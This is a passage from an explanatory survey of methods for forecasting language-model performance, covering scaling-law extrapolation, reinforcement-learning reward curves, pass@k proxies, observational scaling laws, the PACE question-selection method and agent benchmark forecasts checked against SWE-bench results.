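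*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the uncertainty caused by errors in the exponent rises with the logarithm of the gap between the small runs and the target. If the exponent for compute is off by 0.005, a 300-fold extrapolation changes the predicted loss above the floor by about 3 per cent (0.005 × ln 300). In the example with a total loss of 2.06, of which 0.24 is above the floor, the error is 0.007, or 0.3 per cent of the total. The percentage error in total loss is smaller because most of that loss is the floor, which training cannot reduce.

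Ordinary error bars tend to be too narrow for forecasting larger runs. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated scaling data and calculated standard 95 per cent intervals for larger runs. The intervals contained all of the larger results only 61 per cent of the time. Even good intervals would fall somewhat short of 95 per cent on this joint test, but not by that much if the results covered only a few scales. The standard formula assumes that the curve has the right shape, and nobody has checked this assumption outside the range of the small runs.

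*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) finds the best-fitting curve's forecast and also the highest forecast among all curves whose error on the small runs is within a chosen tolerance of the best. For the two curves above, this would show a developer that the data allowed both 2.04 and 2.11. A check that needs less computation is to hold out the largest small runs, forecast them from the rest, and see whether the errors grow steadily in one direction. If they do, the slope or the floor is wrong, and extrapolating further will increase the error.

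### How a good loss forecast can miss a test score

Ordinary loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a particular skill may affect very little of that text. Suppose one token in a thousand is part of a solution to a certain kind of problem. If the large model's loss on those tokens is 1.0 higher than expected, its average loss rises by only 0.001. That is 0.05 per cent of an average loss of 2.06, well inside the error of the Delphi forecast.

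The effect on the test could still be huge. In the previous section's example, a model that gave each of ten correct tokens a probability of 0.9 solved 35 per cent of the problems. An extra loss of 1.0 per token lowers that probability to 0.33, so the model solves only about one problem in 60,000. An unexpected increase this large on one skill is unlikely if the data haven't changed, but the forecast of average loss would not reveal it.

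Forecasting the task loss directly removes this problem but produces larger errors. In the ladder experiment, these ranged from 0.3 per cent on HellaSwag to 13.3 per cent on ARC Easy, and averaged about 5 per cent. The effect of a 5 per cent error on the score depends on where the model is on the S-curve. On the four-option test described above, a model with a predicted task loss of 0.8 has a predicted accuracy of 62.5 per cent. If its task loss is actually 0.84, it scores 55 per cent. For a predicted loss of 0.4, near the top of the curve, a 5 per cent error changes the score by only 0.3 points. Developers most want to forecast scores on tests that current models are just beginning to pass, and these scores lie on the steep part of the curve.

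Multiple-choice scoring adds another source of error, which Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. Whether a model answers correctly depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 is right if its most probable wrong option has 0.25, but wrong if that option has 0.35. As models improve, they may give more probability to both the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, because both are more fluent than the alternatives. Accuracy can then rise unevenly even when the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly.

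Bhagia and colleagues got much worse results on MMLU when they included the wrong options in the first step, with an error of 18 per cent instead of 1.3 per cent for the smaller target. It may be hard to predict from small models which wrong answers a large one will give high probability.

Accuracy on some tests doesn't follow a single curve. It may stay at chance and then rise abruptly, fall as models grow, or fall and later recover. A curve fitted to models on one side of such a break can't predict accuracy on the other side, however many models the team trains. For example, the hindsight neglect test measures whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right. In 2025, researchers who checked task-level curves retrospectively found that only a minority extrapolated well.

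Averages over many tests are easier to forecast because some of the errors cancel. Bhagia and colleagues point out that earlier work had forecast either an average over 17 tasks or a single task. A developer can't learn from either forecast which of the 17 abilities will improve.

### Skipping the middle step

If two steps give two chances to go wrong, one answer is to predict accuracy from compute directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about this. They find that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy, as long as the number of tokens per parameter stays the same:

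−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

The formula was tested in 130 experiments on twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. If a model scores 30 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP and 50 per cent at 10²¹, the formula gives 67 per cent at 10²² and 80 per cent at 10²³. It has only two constants, whereas the two-step method has nine, so a few small runs are enough to fit it.

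This seems to contradict the ladder experiment, where predicting accuracy in one step missed by more than 30 points on average. But Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens separately, and their small models were less than a tenth the size of the largest in the newer study. The shape of the curve and the range of the runs could account for the difference. The new formula gives an accuracy near zero for very small models, so it can't describe a multiple-choice test on which they guess, unless researchers first correct for guessing. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, it also can't help a team decide whether to train longer. And neither a power law nor an S-curve can predict a break in the trend.

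Other researchers have replaced the formula with a learned predictor. In January 2026, one group proposed a neural network that works from the losses on individual tokens instead of their average, because an average can hide a change in a few important tokens. *Meta Models* applies a related idea to loss. It first fits the usual scaling law to the 81 small Delphi runs. Then TabPFN, a neural network trained to make predictions from small tables of data, uses each run's settings to predict how much its loss will differ from the law's prediction.

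| Method | Average error on seven larger runs |
|---|---|
| Scaling law plus TabPFN | 0.009 |
| Marin's own forecast | 0.018 |
| TabPFN alone | 0.053 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.128 |
| Scaling law alone | 0.149 |
| NCPL, an earlier neural predictor | 0.204 |

Together, the formula and TabPFN had half the average error of Marin's forecast, and neither did nearly as well alone. TabPFN can learn patterns in the formula's errors, while the formula provides a sensible trend outside the range of the data.

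The method's error at the largest scale was well above its average, however. It missed by 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP, 0.006 at 10²², and 0.032 at 10²³. Marin's forecast for that last run was probably off by less than 0.006, even though the outside analysis had the advantage of being done after the runs had finished. The longest extrapolation matters most to a developer planning its next model, and the older method did better there, though only one run was available for comparison.

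The standard scaling law alone predicted poorly here. Marin's team extrapolated from the same 81 runs with about an eighth of the error, so how a team fits and applies the law can matter more than how many small models it trains.

### Forecasts and the finished model

Advance forecasts would be especially useful for safety, because a company could prepare precautions before a dangerous model exists. Published comparisons tend to come after the model is finished. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, for example, compared the model with the trend of earlier ones on a combined index of benchmarks. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi recounts that the earlier models lay close to a clear line over time and that Mythos came out above it. A forecast based on that line would have underestimated the model.

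He attributes the jump partly to Mythos being larger than its predecessors. A trend over time doesn't account for size, while a scaling law takes the planned size as an input and might have anticipated some of the gain. Developers do use such methods internally. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a scaling-based framework for making pretraining decisions for a trillion-parameter model, but a framework for choosing between designs doesn't have to produce a public forecast of the finished model's capabilities.

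Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave out much of what users notice. OpenAI has published the losses of its own base models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed loss as a measure that companies could share for safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) interprets these figures as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Small differences in the figures mean little, because they come from a small amount of held-out text and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models. But GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, so if this interpretation is right, nearly all of the improvement came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before they answer, and extrapolating pretraining loss would not have predicted it.

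## Predicting the result of reinforcement learning and other post-training

The best model before reinforcement learning may not be the best one after it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then trained it by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions raised the model's score faster than fine-tuning on a random sample, but after reinforcement learning the model fine-tuned on short solutions was significantly worse.

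The way reinforcement learning uses a model's answers helps explain this. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, often 16, and a program checks them. Training then compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem:

advantage = reward − average reward for the problem

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Progress therefore depends on problems that the model solves only some of the time, and an average score doesn't show how many of those there are.

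### Extrapolating the reward curve

One kind of proxy is the early part of the reinforcement-learning run itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, which is the share of a model's answers that are correct:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B and C_mid together describe efficiency, or how quickly the model approaches its ceiling.

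Two of their fits for the same 8-billion-parameter model show why the ceiling matters. The runs differed in batch size, the number of answers used for each update. With a batch of 768, the fitted ceiling was 0.610 and C_mid was 2,542 chip-hours. With a batch of 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645 but C_mid was 10,909 chip-hours. The table shows the pass rates that the fitted curves give if we assume both runs start at 0.30.

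| Chip-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A team that compared the two settings after 4,000 or 16,000 hours would choose the smaller batch, which is worse for a run of 100,000 hours. Allowing longer answers also slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling.

The study took more than 400,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 hours, extended the stable ones, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Some changes raised the ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Many others, such as how training averages the loss over answers, mainly changed efficiency. Three repeats of the final recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences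 below 0.02 as noise.

In the largest test, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 hours. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, although the run was levelling off near 0.65.

This was a less demanding test than the doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93 per cent of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98 per cent by 100,000, so the forecast covered only the last, flattest part of the curve. The curve for the mixture-of-experts model, fitted to 16,000 hours and extended to 45,000, gives 90 and 98 per cent. These forecasts also saved only half to two-thirds of a run's compute, whereas small pretraining runs can reduce compute by factors of hundreds or thousands.

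### Why short runs reveal little about the ceiling

The ceiling is hard to estimate from short runs for the same reason that the floor of a loss curve is. Suppose two runs start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 10,000 hours, and the other has a ceiling of 0.80 and a C_mid of 16,000 hours. Their pass rates differ by at most 0.006 in the first 4,000 hours, a gap that ordinary variation between runs would hide. At 100,000 hours, their pass rates are 0.56 and 0.72.

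For this reason, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a straight line for most of its runs instead of estimating a ceiling. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. The line can fit the middle of an S-curve well, but it never levels off.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both shapes on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. Both shapes fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so the early results gave little indication of which to trust. In the later steps, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a run trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

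Forecasts were reliable for mathematics, which both runs had trained on, but much less so for programming and planning tests. This is an important limit on the results of Khatri and colleagues, who measured the pass rate mainly on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. They also saw runs with small batches stop improving on outside benchmarks while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. For those runs, an accurate forecast of the pass rate would have given a misleading picture of the finished model.

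*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well forecasting methods can predict the rest of a training run from its first 20 per cent. It uses 150 public reinforcement-learning runs collected from more than 20 projects, along with other kinds of training run. Each method's score, called its skill, measures how much it reduces the error of a forecast that the last observed value will never change. A skill of 0 means no reduction, and 1 means a perfect forecast.

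| Forecasting method | Loss curves | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Best curve-fitting method | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Best language model | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The language models also received the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code. The description and code account for about a third of the lead that the best model, Claude Opus 5, has over curve fitting on reinforcement learning. But when Zhao and colleagues simulated stopping all but the most promising runs in a group, choosing reinforcement learning runs by the language models' better forecasts of individual curves worked no better than keeping the current leaders.

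These results are much worse than those of Khatri and colleagues, but the prediction tasks differed. Public logs often contain noisy rewards, and Zhao and colleagues used only the first fifth of each run. Khatri and colleagues averaged scores over 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, selected recipes that trained stably, and used a third to a half of each run.

A smooth curve can't predict a sudden failure. Zhao and colleagues ran a separate test of warning systems on 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best system caught 41 per cent of the failures, excluding one that used part of the definition of failure. More specific measurements may work better than the reward curve. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable once 10 to 15 per cent of answers were cut off for length, and they recommend monitoring this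 share.

Even accurate fits may not reveal a general law. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested predictions at 10 to 100 times the compute used for fitting. In the game Craftax, its fitted laws were accurate, but the best result for each amount of compute did not follow a single trend throughout training. The study argues that scaling laws do not exist for every reinforcement-learning environment.

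### When a high score after fine-tuning misleads

A developer can save more by choosing a starting model before reinforcement learning begins. Many teams start from the model that scores highest after supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. Kang and colleagues tested this practice on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained hundreds of models, using more than a million chip-hours, and scored them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

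Repeating the same examples during fine-tuning was one way to get a misleadingly high score. The Mistral model's score after fine-tuning kept rising for four passes through the examples, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two passes of fine-tuning. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning raised the score substantially, but the score after reinforcement learning was lower than it was without fine-tuning.

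As the models trained repeatedly on the same examples, their loss on held-out solutions eventually rose, even while their benchmark scores improved. The rise was a warning sign that the models were overfitting to the solutions they had seen. This likely made their attempts at a new problem more alike, leaving reinforcement learning with fewer differences between good and bad answers to learn from.

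Held-out loss is a fair way to compare models only when they trained on the same kind of data. If one model trained on short solutions and another on long ones, a held-out set of short solutions would favour the first, regardless of how well it would do after reinforcement learning. To choose between data sets, Kang and colleagues instead measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in many attempts.

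### Success within k attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

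If a model answers a problem ten times and is right twice, its pass@1 is 20 per cent. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, 56 include only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ would give 67 per cent, because it tends to underestimate pass@k when the number of sampled answers is small.

Two models with similar pass@1 scores can have very different prospects in post-training. Suppose model A solves half the problems on a test 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other half, while model B solves the first half 70 per cent of the time and the second half 5 per cent of the time.

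| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Pass@64 | 50% | 98% |

Model A is better today, but if the training problems resemble the test, it will learn nothing directly from half of them. With 16 answers per problem, model B has a 56 per cent chance of getting at least one right on each of the harder problems, so training has correct answers to reinforce.

Kang and colleagues compared each proxy's ranking of the fine-tuned models with their ranking after reinforcement learning. The table shows the rank correlations.

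| Model | What varied in fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Number of examples and repetitions | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | Number of examples and repetitions | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | Choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Under the normal-distribution model used earlier, raising the correlation from 0.69 to 0.94 would raise decision accuracy from about 74 to 89 per cent. Ranking the candidates this way requires no reinforcement learning. To predict the final score, a team also has to train a few of the candidates fully and fit a line to their results.

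The measurement takes a lot of compute for an evaluation, but much less than training. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem, which comes to 128,000 answers on a 500-problem test. Cheng and colleagues generated about that many in 16 of their 200 initial training steps.

Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics, with GRPO and fairly small models. They left Qwen out of the numerical comparison because its final scores were nearly the same however they had fine-tuned it, so there was little variation to predict. A high pass@64 is also less meaningful on tests where a model can guess, since 64 random guesses at a four-option question will almost certainly include the right answer.

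Pass@k before training is not a strict limit on what a model can learn. On a planning task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On many other tests, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell. Reinforcement learning can make some rare correct approaches common and eliminate others. A team that will let its finished model try each problem many times therefore needs to forecast pass@k after training, for which pass@1 may be a poor guide.

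Success on the training subject is also a poor predictor of performance on other subjects. Training on the same mathematics problems moved the scores of Cheng and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. By contrast, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left scores on six general benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. A developer would have to test other abilities separately.

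### Predicting from the pretrained model

The pretrained model's loss is an even earlier proxy. Shen and colleagues tested it with small models that learned chess from records of human games. The models then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, lower pretraining loss went with a higher final score. The strength of the rank correlation rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at 10²⁰.

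Their formula for the final score is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Models pretrained on more tokens generally gained faster. For example, if one checkpoint scores 20 at C_ref and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while one pretrained for longer scores 24 and gains 7, they score 30 and 38 after a hundredfold increase, so the gap doubles. Longer pretraining therefore preserved the ranking in these experiments, but longer supervised fine-tuning could reverse it.

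The formula holds only for one post-training recipe, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The correlations also come partly from comparing weak models with strong ones. A follow-up with a 1-billion-parameter language model found a similar pattern in mathematics but has the same weakness, because it compared 14 checkpoints trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Neither test shows how well loss would rank two data sets for models of the same size trained for the same time.

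Tasks without a single correct answer need other measurements. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes RuDE, which scores how well a base model tells better answers from worse ones. Three models broadly kept their RuDE order after reinforcement learning on HealthBench, a test of health advice. A 4-billion-parameter model improved more than an older one with 7 billion. But random guessing would order three models correctly one time in six.

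Earlier post-training runs may predict the result of a new run better than any measurement of the base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that separate reinforcement-learning runs tend to improve performance on the same problems, and that existing checkpoints predict these gains better than signals calculated in advance. This would favour developers who have kept checkpoints from similar runs.

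### Revealing an ability early by fine-tuning

If a small model can't do a task at all, a developer can fine-tune it on examples of the task and see whether the ability appears. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) turns this into a forecasting method. It models performance as flat until pretraining loss falls to a threshold, after which performance rises. Fine-tuning moves the threshold so that weaker models can do the task, and more examples move it further.

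Suppose models show an ability after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples only if their pretraining loss is 2.4 or below. With 1,000 examples the threshold is 2.3, and with 100 it is 2.2. If the trend continues, the threshold should be about 2.1 with ten examples, which are few enough to put in the prompt instead of training on them. A developer could then use a scaling law to estimate how much pretraining compute a model needs to reach a loss of 2.1. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve, which they called an emergence law, to many such fine-tuning runs and extrapolated it to very small amounts of data.

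The method needs enough examples to fine-tune on, and at least some of the small models must acquire the ability. It predicts what a model will do with only a few examples, but developers now post-train their models heavily, so an ability may appear in finished products well before pretrained models can show it with so few. For these products, the results of fine-tuning on many examples may be more informative than the extrapolation to a few, though fine-tuning on one task is still a rough substitute for full post-training.

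## Predicting scores from other models' public results

Developers have released hundreds of models, and many of their benchmark scores are public. If scores on different tests follow a common pattern, a researcher can use that pattern to predict a new model's score on an expensive test without training any models.

### Observational scaling laws

A single scaling law can't describe several families of models, because some families gain much more capability from the same compute than others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) puts the families on a common scale by estimating each model's abilities from its benchmark scores.

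The study used about 100 public models. Its main analysis covers 77 pretrained models from 21 families, scored on eight benchmarks in areas including knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of these scores, called components, that capture the most variation between models. The first component is roughly an average of all eight scores and explains nearly 80 per cent of the variation. The first three together explain about 97 per cent, so three numbers are enough to closely approximate a model's eight scores.

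Two formulas connect these components to compute and to a new task:

S = θ log₁₀(C) + ν

score on the new task = 1 / (1 + e^−(β·S + α))

S is the model's list of components and C is its training compute. Each family has its own θ and ν, while β and α depend only on the task. In the Llama 2 family, for example, ten times more compute raised the first component by 0.52, compared with 0.13 in the older OPT family. But because β and α are the same for every family, a Llama 2 model and an OPT model with the same S should get the same score on the new task. The second formula doesn't include C, so it also works for models whose developers keep their compute secret.

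To use the method, a researcher runs some existing models on the new task, fits β and α, and uses them to predict a stronger model's score. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47 available for fitting.

They tested the method on tasks that other researchers had called emergent, fitting the curve to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. The table shows the root-mean-square error in points.

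| Task | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the predictions remained accurate.

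The method also worked on agent benchmarks. It used the scores of weaker chat models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 to within about 1.5 points on AgentBench, and GPT-4's score to within about 6 points on AgentBoard. Programming scores had the largest weight in both predictions. These results are encouraging, but there were too few held-out models to tell how often such a forecast would fail.

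### Choosing 100 cheap questions to predict an agent's score

Agent tests are expensive because each task can take many steps. For example, having Claude Sonnet 4.5 try to fix the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while a question from an ordinary benchmark typically costs about a cent. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) looked for 100 ordinary questions that would together predict the score on an agent benchmark.

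They had scores for 14 recent models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The questions came from a pool of about 44,000 in 19 benchmarks, none of which involves an agent. There were four agent benchmarks to predict:

- SWE-bench Verified
- SWE-bench Multimodal, where bug reports include images such as screenshots
- SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests that expose a bug
- GAIA, where it answers questions by browsing the web and using tools

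All 14 models used the same harness, OpenHands, for the agent tasks.

PACE first gives each question a relevance score, which is the absolute value of the rank correlation between the models' results on that question and their scores on the agent benchmark. Suppose five models score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on the benchmark. A question that only the best two answer correctly has a relevance of 0.87. A question that only the worst two answer correctly also has a relevance of 0.87, because PACE ignores the sign of the correlation. A question that every model answers correctly is useless because it doesn't distinguish between them.

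Choosing questions by relevance alone might produce 100 that all measure the same thing. PACE also calculates each question's leverage, its contribution to the main patterns of difference between models across the whole pool. It builds one list of the questions with the highest relevance and another of those with the highest relevance multiplied by leverage, for a total of 100 different questions.

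A linear regression on each list then predicts the agent score, and PACE blends the two results:

prediction = λ × (prediction from the relevance list) + (1 − λ) × (prediction from the leverage list)

The agent scores used to fit the regression are noisy because each benchmark has only a few hundred tasks. Song and colleagues redraw the tasks at random 300 times, allowing repeats, and fit the regression to all the resulting averages. This reduced the average error from 4.6 to 3.8 points. They fit a separate regression to the differences between two models' answers to predict which model is better.

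### Testing PACE on models it hasn't seen

With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent scores by chance. Even if all 44,000 questions were unrelated to agent skills, roughly 100 would still have a relevance of 0.75 or more across 13 models. Song and colleagues therefore held out each of the 14 models in turn, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the held-out model's score.

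| Agent benchmark | Average error, points | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error but rank the models least accurately, probably because the models' scores are close together. When scores are that close, even guessing the average can give a small error. Song and colleagues don't report the error from always guessing the other models' average, but one of their comparisons approximates this. Lasso, a regression that sets weak weights to zero, missed by 7.5 points on average with the strongest penalty and had a rank correlation of zero, which suggests that it was predicting little more than the average. PACE's error was roughly half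 as large.

The test also shows why PACE chooses the questions separately from fitting the regression. When Lasso did both at once, with the best penalty for each benchmark, it fitted the 14 models to within 0.5 points but missed held-out models by 5.7. PACE fitted the 14 models less closely, to within 2.9 points, but predicted held-out models better.

The average error depends only modestly on using exactly 100 questions. It was 4.0 points with 25 questions and 3.3 with 400, though these differences are uncertain because the study gives no error bars. Each round of the test could also choose different questions, so the results show how well the procedure works, not how well one fixed list will predict future models.

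### What PACE saves

Running all four agent benchmarks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $1,270. A set of 100 ordinary questions costs about a dollar, so a separate set for each benchmark would cost a few dollars. Running a random sample of the agent tasks also saves money, but Song and colleagues found that it cost about 100 times as much as PACE for equally good predictions.

These figures leave out the cost of building the proxy. Every calibration model has to be run on the agent benchmarks and on the full pool of ordinary questions, which would cost up to about $900 per model at the same prices. Song and colleagues took the agent scores from an existing leaderboard. Building a proxy saves money for a team that tests many models, provided the new models resemble the calibration models closely enough for the same questions to predict their scores.

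### Forecasting agents that don't exist yet

PACE needs a finished model to answer the test questions. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what the best agents would score about a year later, before anyone could test the models.

They compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability and then used an S-shaped curve to convert it into a score. That measure was either Ruan and colleagues' first component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

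To test the methods, they used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, fitting each method to the older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. Predicting from release date by way of the first component gave the smallest typical error, 8.2 points, followed by release date by way of Elo, at 9.5. They chose Elo for the real forecast because almost every leading model had a public Elo rating.

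Pimpale and colleagues also had to account for elicitation, the effort developers put into the harness and prompts to get the best performance from a model. Their own harness was simple, with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with it and 62.2 per cent with the best public harness. They therefore made a low forecast from 17 models in their own harness and a high forecast that also used the best published results.

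For January 2026, the paper forecasts 54 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87 per cent with high elicitation, though elsewhere it gives 55 and 85 per cent. Its forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, are 55 and 66 per cent. For RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, it forecasts a score of 0.73, where 1 matches human experts.

### What happened on SWE-bench Verified

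The high forecast was close. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 per cent in November 2025, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, There's AI For That's collection of developer-reported scores. A community article on Hugging Face (2025) still called this the record in late December. The low forecast was far off. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the same model had scored 76.8 per cent on a leaderboard that gave every model only a command line and a simple loop.

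| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best agents, January 2026 | 85 to 87% | 80.9% |
| Simple agents, January 2026 | 54 to 55% | 76.8% (February) |
| Best agents reach 90% | Around March 2026 | 93.9% by April 2026 |
| Simple agents reach 90% | January 2028 | 97.0% by September 2026 |

The 93.9 per cent is the score that insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists for Claude Mythos Preview, which was not yet generally available. The last result, from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), is for Claude Opus 5 in a simple harness.

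Pimpale and colleagues expected a gap of 30 points or more between simple and elaborate harnesses, but the gap had nearly closed for the strongest models. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at between 77.8 and 79 per cent in three different harnesses. One likely reason is that developers had begun to train models to reason at length and use tools, so the models relied less on the harness to organise their work. Apollo Research (2025) had warned that the forecasts didn't account for this kind of progress and might be too conservative. As of January, the low forecast had proved too conservative, but the high one had not.

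Even the successful forecast is hard to interpret, because the benchmark has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Vals AI now lists the benchmark as archived.

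A model that failed those 82 problems and passed all the others would score about 84 per cent. To reach 97 per cent, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82. The faulty tests may accept some correct solutions, so this doesn't prove that the model had memorised the answers. But the forecast that agents would pass 90 per cent could have come true partly because models had learned what these tests accept.

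### The best score for a given compute budget

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use results from several thousand post-trained open models to estimate the best score a developer could realistically reach with a given compute budget. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimate the score that 98 per cent of models don't exceed. They don't use the single best score because it may come from an unusual or faulty result.

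Zhang and colleagues' curve has the same S-shape as the one that converts task loss into accuracy, but its input is the logarithm of pretraining compute. They penalise the curve about 49 times as much for being a point too low as for being a point too high, so only about 2 per cent of the models lie above it. Ordinary regression would put the curve through the middle of the data.

For 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the compute of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the estimates are:

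| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied difficult reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional and academic knowledge | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To test whether such estimates hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. The curves for BBH, MMLU-Pro, MUSR and GPQA were stable, and the share of newer models below them stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. Too many newer models scored above the MATH curve and, to a lesser extent, the IFEval curve. The curves also remained a reasonable upper limit for about 2,400 other open models released up to March 2026,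 with MATH again the main exception.

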